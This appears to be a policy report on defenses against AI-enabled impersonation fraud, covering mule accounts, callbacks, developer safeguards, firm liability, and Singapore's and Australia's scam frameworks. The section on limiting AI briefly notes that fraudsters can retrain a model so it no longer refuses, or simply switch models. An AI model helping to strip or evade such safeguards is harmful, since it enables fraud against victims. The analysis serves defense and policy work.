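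An early OpenAI detector caught 26 percent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human-written text. Suppose a filter for scam messages has the same error rates, 1 message in 1,000 is a scam, and the filter blocks every message it flags. The filter is then worth using only if a scam message does about 350 times as much harm as an honest message does good. If the developer instead checked everything an account had written, and this cut false alarms to 0.1 percent, a scam message would need to do only about four times as much harm as an honest message does good.

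The table applies these tests. The last column grades the evidence that a defense reduces fraud or changes what offenders do.

| Defense | Raises a cost AI hasn't cut? | Fraudster pays per | Ways around it | Time to work | Cost to honest users | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing mule accounts and freezing money | Mostly | Payment | Cryptocurrency, forged identities | Hours or days | Some wrongly frozen accounts | Weak: similar action hurt software counterfeiters; missing for mules |
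| Payee checks and holds on risky payments | Mostly | Payment | Cryptocurrency, transfers abroad, split payments | Months or years | Delays | Weak: British losses fell, but the cause is uncertain |
| Callbacks on a known number | Yes | Contact | Changing the number on file, demanding secrecy | Immediate | A few minutes | Missing |
| Closing marketplaces, sanctioning launderers | Yes | Payment | Rival marketplaces | Months or years | Low | Strong that the 2025 ban moved the trade; missing for the 2026 sanctions |
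| Raids and arrests | Yes | Raid | Moving abroad | Years | Low | Strong that effects on attack services faded; weak for fraud |
| Blocking false numbers and sender names | Partly | Contact | Real numbers, messaging apps | Months | Some lost calls | Strong that callers adapt; weak that fraud falls |
| AI decoys | Only if banks close the accounts they find | Contact or account | Hanging up, cryptocurrency | Months | Very low | Missing |
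| Bans and safeguards at AI companies | No | Contact or ban | Another model | Days | Refusals, less privacy | Weak for beginners; missing for organized groups |
| Detecting cloned voices | No | Contact | Text, new voice software | Months | Many false alarms | Missing |
| Longer sentences | Yes | Conviction | Working from abroad | Years | Low | Strong, from other crimes, that they add little |

Callbacks and closing mule accounts rank at the top despite weak or missing evidence, because callbacks cost a company very little and closing a mule account can protect the next victim even if it deters nobody. Decoys would rank higher if banks acted quickly on the accounts that decoys reveal. Closing mule accounts would rank lower if most fraudsters switched to cryptocurrency.

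### Catching offenders or protecting victims?

The best argument for putting police first is that arresting one gang can protect everybody it would have attacked, while protection has to cover every potential victim, year after year. Anderson, Barton and colleagues (2012) made this argument in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* after comparing what criminals earned with what everyone else spent on defense. The botnet behind a third of the spam sent in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent over $1 billion on preventing spam. Even a third of that spending is more than 100 times what the owners earned.

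Anderson and colleagues estimated that the world spends about $400 million a year on policing cybercrime, compared with $3.4 billion on antivirus software and roughly $10 billion on companies' general defenses. They concluded that society should perhaps spend less on protection and certainly spend far more on catching offenders. They also argued that inflated counts of attackers had discouraged some police forces, even though a few gangs were behind many of the incidents.

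Their follow-up, *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), reached the same conclusion. It added that the authorities are particularly bad at prosecuting people who run the infrastructure other criminals use. Most cybercriminals "operate with impunity", according to the group's summary, *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, in Light Blue Touchpaper.

However, the extreme imbalance comes from spam and malicious software. In the 2012 figures for payment cards, banks and merchants spent about $2.4 billion on defense against fraud that cost about $9.2 billion. These are rough estimates, partly scaled up from British data, but they suggest much less waste. Impersonation fraud resembles card fraud more than spam because each successful attempt takes a substantial sum, so the argument for cutting antivirus budgets is a poor reason to cut payment controls.

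More money for police also doesn't help if the offender's government won't cooperate. Anderson and colleagues wanted the spammers arrested but noted that Russia had not cooperated enough for that to happen. The best argument for payment controls is that the receiving bank can freeze a stolen payment wherever the caller is, without knowing whether the victim heard a cloned voice or a human actor. The main objections are that fraudsters move to payments the controls don't cover, and that banks will sometimes stop people from spending their own money.

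Police can do most by arresting people who are hard to replace, such as major launderers and experienced organizers. They can also help banks act faster. Britain's fraud strategy of March 2026 provides more than £250 million over three years, including £30 million for a center where police, banks, telecom firms and online platforms will work together to block messages and freeze accounts, according to the Wilson Center's *A Turning Point in Vienna*.

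### Limiting AI or adapting to it?

Anderljung and Hazell argue that limits on AI capabilities are justified when other defenses are inadequate, the potential harm is large, and the limits can target misuse without blocking much honest use. Fraud meets these conditions only in part. A phishing email looks much like a marketing email, so a model that refuses to write one will often refuse to write the other. A determined fraudster can also retrain a model so that it no longer refuses.

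They still see a role for developers. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can log suspicious requests and restrict users who keep making them. The best argument for AI safeguards is that a developer may see a whole operation before any victim pays, while each bank sees only a few of the payments.

Anderljung and Hazell also point out that misuse often requires things other than AI. Someone who uses AI to design a poison still has to make it, so governments can control the chemicals. Similarly, fraudsters often need mule accounts. Making these accounts harder to get and keep limits what fraudsters can do with any AI model, without restricting anyone else's use of AI.

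In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) doubt that controls on models can keep working as AI spreads. By one estimate, training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained 56 models with more computing power than was used to train GPT-3. Bernardi and colleagues therefore want society to adapt, by which they mean reducing the harm from AI capabilities that people already have.

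Adaptation to AI misuse includes avoiding the misuse, defending against it and remedying the harm. For fraud, avoidance includes closing mule accounts and threatening punishment, defense includes callbacks to verify requests, and remedies include refunds. Avoidance can deter fraudsters directly. Defense deters them only if they notice that fewer attempts succeed, and a refund alone doesn't reduce what the fraudster gains.

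Later work has broadened the idea. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts measures by whether they help society resist a shock, keep functioning during it, recover from it, or become less vulnerable to the next one. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) expect AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, and recommend better public education about AI-enabled attacks as well as research on defenses.

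The best argument for adaptation is that it works whichever model the fraudster uses, including one that nobody can withdraw. But adaptation includes nearly every defense in the table that AI companies don't run, so a government that accepts the argument still has to choose among them. Markus Anderljung is an author of both papers, and both support using AI safeguards alongside other defenses. They disagree mainly about how long the safeguards will remain useful.

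### Making firms pay for fraud

Governments could make firms bear the losses from fraud instead of choosing each defense themselves. A firm that has to pay for fraud has reason to look for the cheapest way to prevent it, and it knows its own systems better than a regulator does. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of American credit cards. The law caps a cardholder's losses from unauthorized charges at $50, which encourages banks to invest in security.

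The share of fraud losses a firm bears affects which defenses it will buy. Suppose fraud through one bank's accounts costs victims $10 million a year, and a monitoring system costing $2 million a year would halve that. If the bank bears none of the losses, it saves nothing by buying the system. If it bears half, it saves $2.5 million and buys it. If the law splits the losses equally among this bank, another bank, a telecom firm and a social media platform, the bank saves only $1.25 million and doesn't buy the system, even though it would save the four firms a total of $3 million after its cost.

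A firm's incentive to prevent fraud also depends on when it has to pay. In Britain, banks must refund most victims even if the banks did nothing wrong, so they benefit from any defense that works. If a firm pays only when it breaches a listed duty, it has reason to meet those duties but little reason to do more. Listed duties are easier for firms to accept and plan for than refunds owed regardless of fault, but the regulator must choose the right duties and update them when fraudsters adapt.

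### Singapore and Australia

Singapore and Australia both divide responsibility for scams among several industries. Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework is in force, but most of the duties in Australia's Scams Prevention Framework have yet to begin.

| | Singapore | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | Banks, payment firms, mobile operators | Banks, telecom firms, digital platforms |
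| Frauds covered | Phishing | Scams more generally |
| Who pays the victim | A firm that breached its duties; otherwise the loss can stay with the victim | Firms at fault, under proposed rules for splitting the bill; possibly automatic refunds below A$3,000 |
| Position in late 2026 | In force since December 16, 2024 | Most duties begin on March 31, 2027 |

The Singapore framework sets duties for each type of firm and expects firms that breach them to pay victims, according to the law firm Allen & Gledhill (2024). After a public consultation, the authorities added a duty for financial institutions to watch for fraud, as Goh and Tok report in *Singapore to implement Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams*. But the framework covers only phishing, so it gives banks less reason to prevent authorized payment fraud, where voice cloning helps fraudsters most.

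Victims in Singapore can still lose disputes with their banks. In June 2026, a tribunal left a man with a S$3,800 loss because he had ignored repeated warnings from his bank, according to CNA's *Man lost S$3,800 in card phishing scam after clicking on TikTok ad*. It is unclear from the article whether the framework applied. Decisions like this encourage customers to read warnings, but also encourage banks to send many of them, since a warning can protect the bank even if it doesn't stop the fraud.

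Singapore has since moved toward controls that cover every bank. In September 2026, parliament passed a law that lets police order banks and telecom firms to share information and disable accounts linked to scams. Some members worried that innocent people would lose access to their money, according to CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info*. In early 2027, the central bank will also begin a study for an AI system to detect scams across banks, Zaidi (2026) reports in *Singapore working towards industry-wide AI system to detect scams across banks*. Sharing information this way could reveal a mule who receives small payments from customers of many banks, even if no single bank would find its own customers' payments suspicious.

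Australia's framework is broader. It requires banks, telecom firms and digital platforms to prevent, detect, disrupt, report and respond to scams, according to *Scams Prevention Framework*, a summary by ASIC, the country's corporate regulator. Firms face penalties of up to A$50 million per breach, and victims can sue for damages, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Victims can also take complaints about all three industries to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, an independent body that resolves disputes with financial firms.

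AFCA will start hearing complaints under the framework on March 31, 2027, and its final rules for these cases were still pending in late October, according to *ASIC moves to update AFCA oversight ahead of scams framework* (Martin, 2026). Since March 2026, AFCA has been able to examine the role of the receiving bank and the mule account, which gives receiving banks a reason to look for mules before the rest of the framework begins.

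Who will pay is less certain. The Australian Treasury (2026) said in May that the government wanted firms to refund verified losses below A$3,000 automatically. The government also proposed rules for splitting liability among several firms, according to Mallesons' *Countdown to the SPF*. The *Competition and Consumer (Scams Prevention Framework) Rules 2026*, dated August 31, cover definitions and exceptions but have no section on refunds.

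Automatic refunds would strengthen the case for preventing small frauds, which AI has made much more profitable. They would also save the cost of investigating each claim. If an investigation costs A$500 and the average claim is A$1,000, checking every claim saves money only if more than half the claims are false.

But criminals might exploit automatic refunds, as Martin reports in *Australia's scam crackdown just got mandatory*. Someone could send A$2,900 to an accomplice, claim to be a scam victim and collect a full refund from the bank while the accomplice keeps the payment. Banks would prefer to pay compensation only when they have breached a code. The Treasury has asked whether victims should bear part of the loss. Limiting how often one person can get an automatic refund, and investigating the receiving account each time, would make false claims harder to repeat without making honest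 victims share the loss.

### How much effort should AI developers spend on fraud?

AI developers also have to prevent misuse that could do far more damage in a single attempt, and partial safeguards are much less useful against it than against fraud. Suppose criminals make 100 fraud attempts, each with a 5 percent chance of taking $2,000. The expected loss is $10,000, and a safeguard that stops nine in ten of the frauds that would have succeeded cuts it to $1,000. Banks may recover some of the money or refund the victim, although neither undoes the distress. The developer can also learn from the frauds that succeed and improve the safeguard.

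Now suppose that 100 people each have a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster that nobody can undo. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99 percent. The same safeguard lowers each person's chance to 0.5 percent, but the chance of at least one disaster is then 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39 percent. Developers can't rely on improving safeguards after someone succeeds, so they need strong ones before they release the model.

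Lower profits also won't deter someone who attacks for ideological reasons. A defense might still stop that person by making the attack require more money or skill than they have.

This supports putting the strictest limits on capabilities that could cause mass harm. Anderljung and Hazell describe researchers who reversed a setting in drug-discovery software and, within hours on a 2015 laptop, produced a list of more than 40,000 toxic molecules. Defending the public against a new chemical weapon is much harder than stopping a suspicious bank transfer, so early restrictions on such capabilities are easier to justify.

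Developers' safety frameworks seem to follow similar priorities. Passages from Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks quoted in *STACK* (2025) focus on catastrophic or severe misuse, such as terrorists using a model to develop a biological weapon, though the companies may have revised them since then. An ordinary fraud does far less harm, and the companies' published actions against fraud have mostly been account bans. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft signed an accord against scams in March 2026, but its commitments are voluntary, according to the Wilson Center.

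Experts' ratings of AI risks also suggest this. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over the next five years. The experts rated dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information as the five most severe. They assigned the most responsibility for AI risks in general to developers and to governments and other rule-makers. Commonwealth Bank funded the study, and banks could benefit if responsibility fell on others, but the researchers say the bank did not influence the results.

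Fraud could still do enormous harm through many small thefts. The survey counted financial losses above $100 billion as catastrophic. INTERPOL estimates that all fraud cost the world $442 billion in 2025, so AI-enabled fraud would exceed $100 billion a year if it caused about 23 percent of those losses. AI-enabled fraud accounted for 4 percent of the losses reported to the FBI that year, although that count is unreliable.

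Some safeguards against fraud also protect against worse crimes. Bernardi and colleagues describe a criminal who uses AI-written phishing messages to steal an arms manufacturer's secrets and then sells them to a foreign state. These messages could look just like ones meant to steal money, so a developer that finds people mass-producing such messages may prevent both crimes.

Developers could do more against fraud by helping banks find mule accounts than by only banning fraudsters. A model that runs a whole scam conversation usually has to tell the victim where to send the money, so the developer may have the account number before the victim pays. A banned fraudster needs a new AI account, which might cost about $34 even with an identity check, but if the developer also tells the bank, the fraudster could lose a mule account worth hundreds of dollars and any money in it. Developers would need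 a lawful way to share these details, and banks would have to check them before freezing anything, because honest sellers also tell people where to send money.
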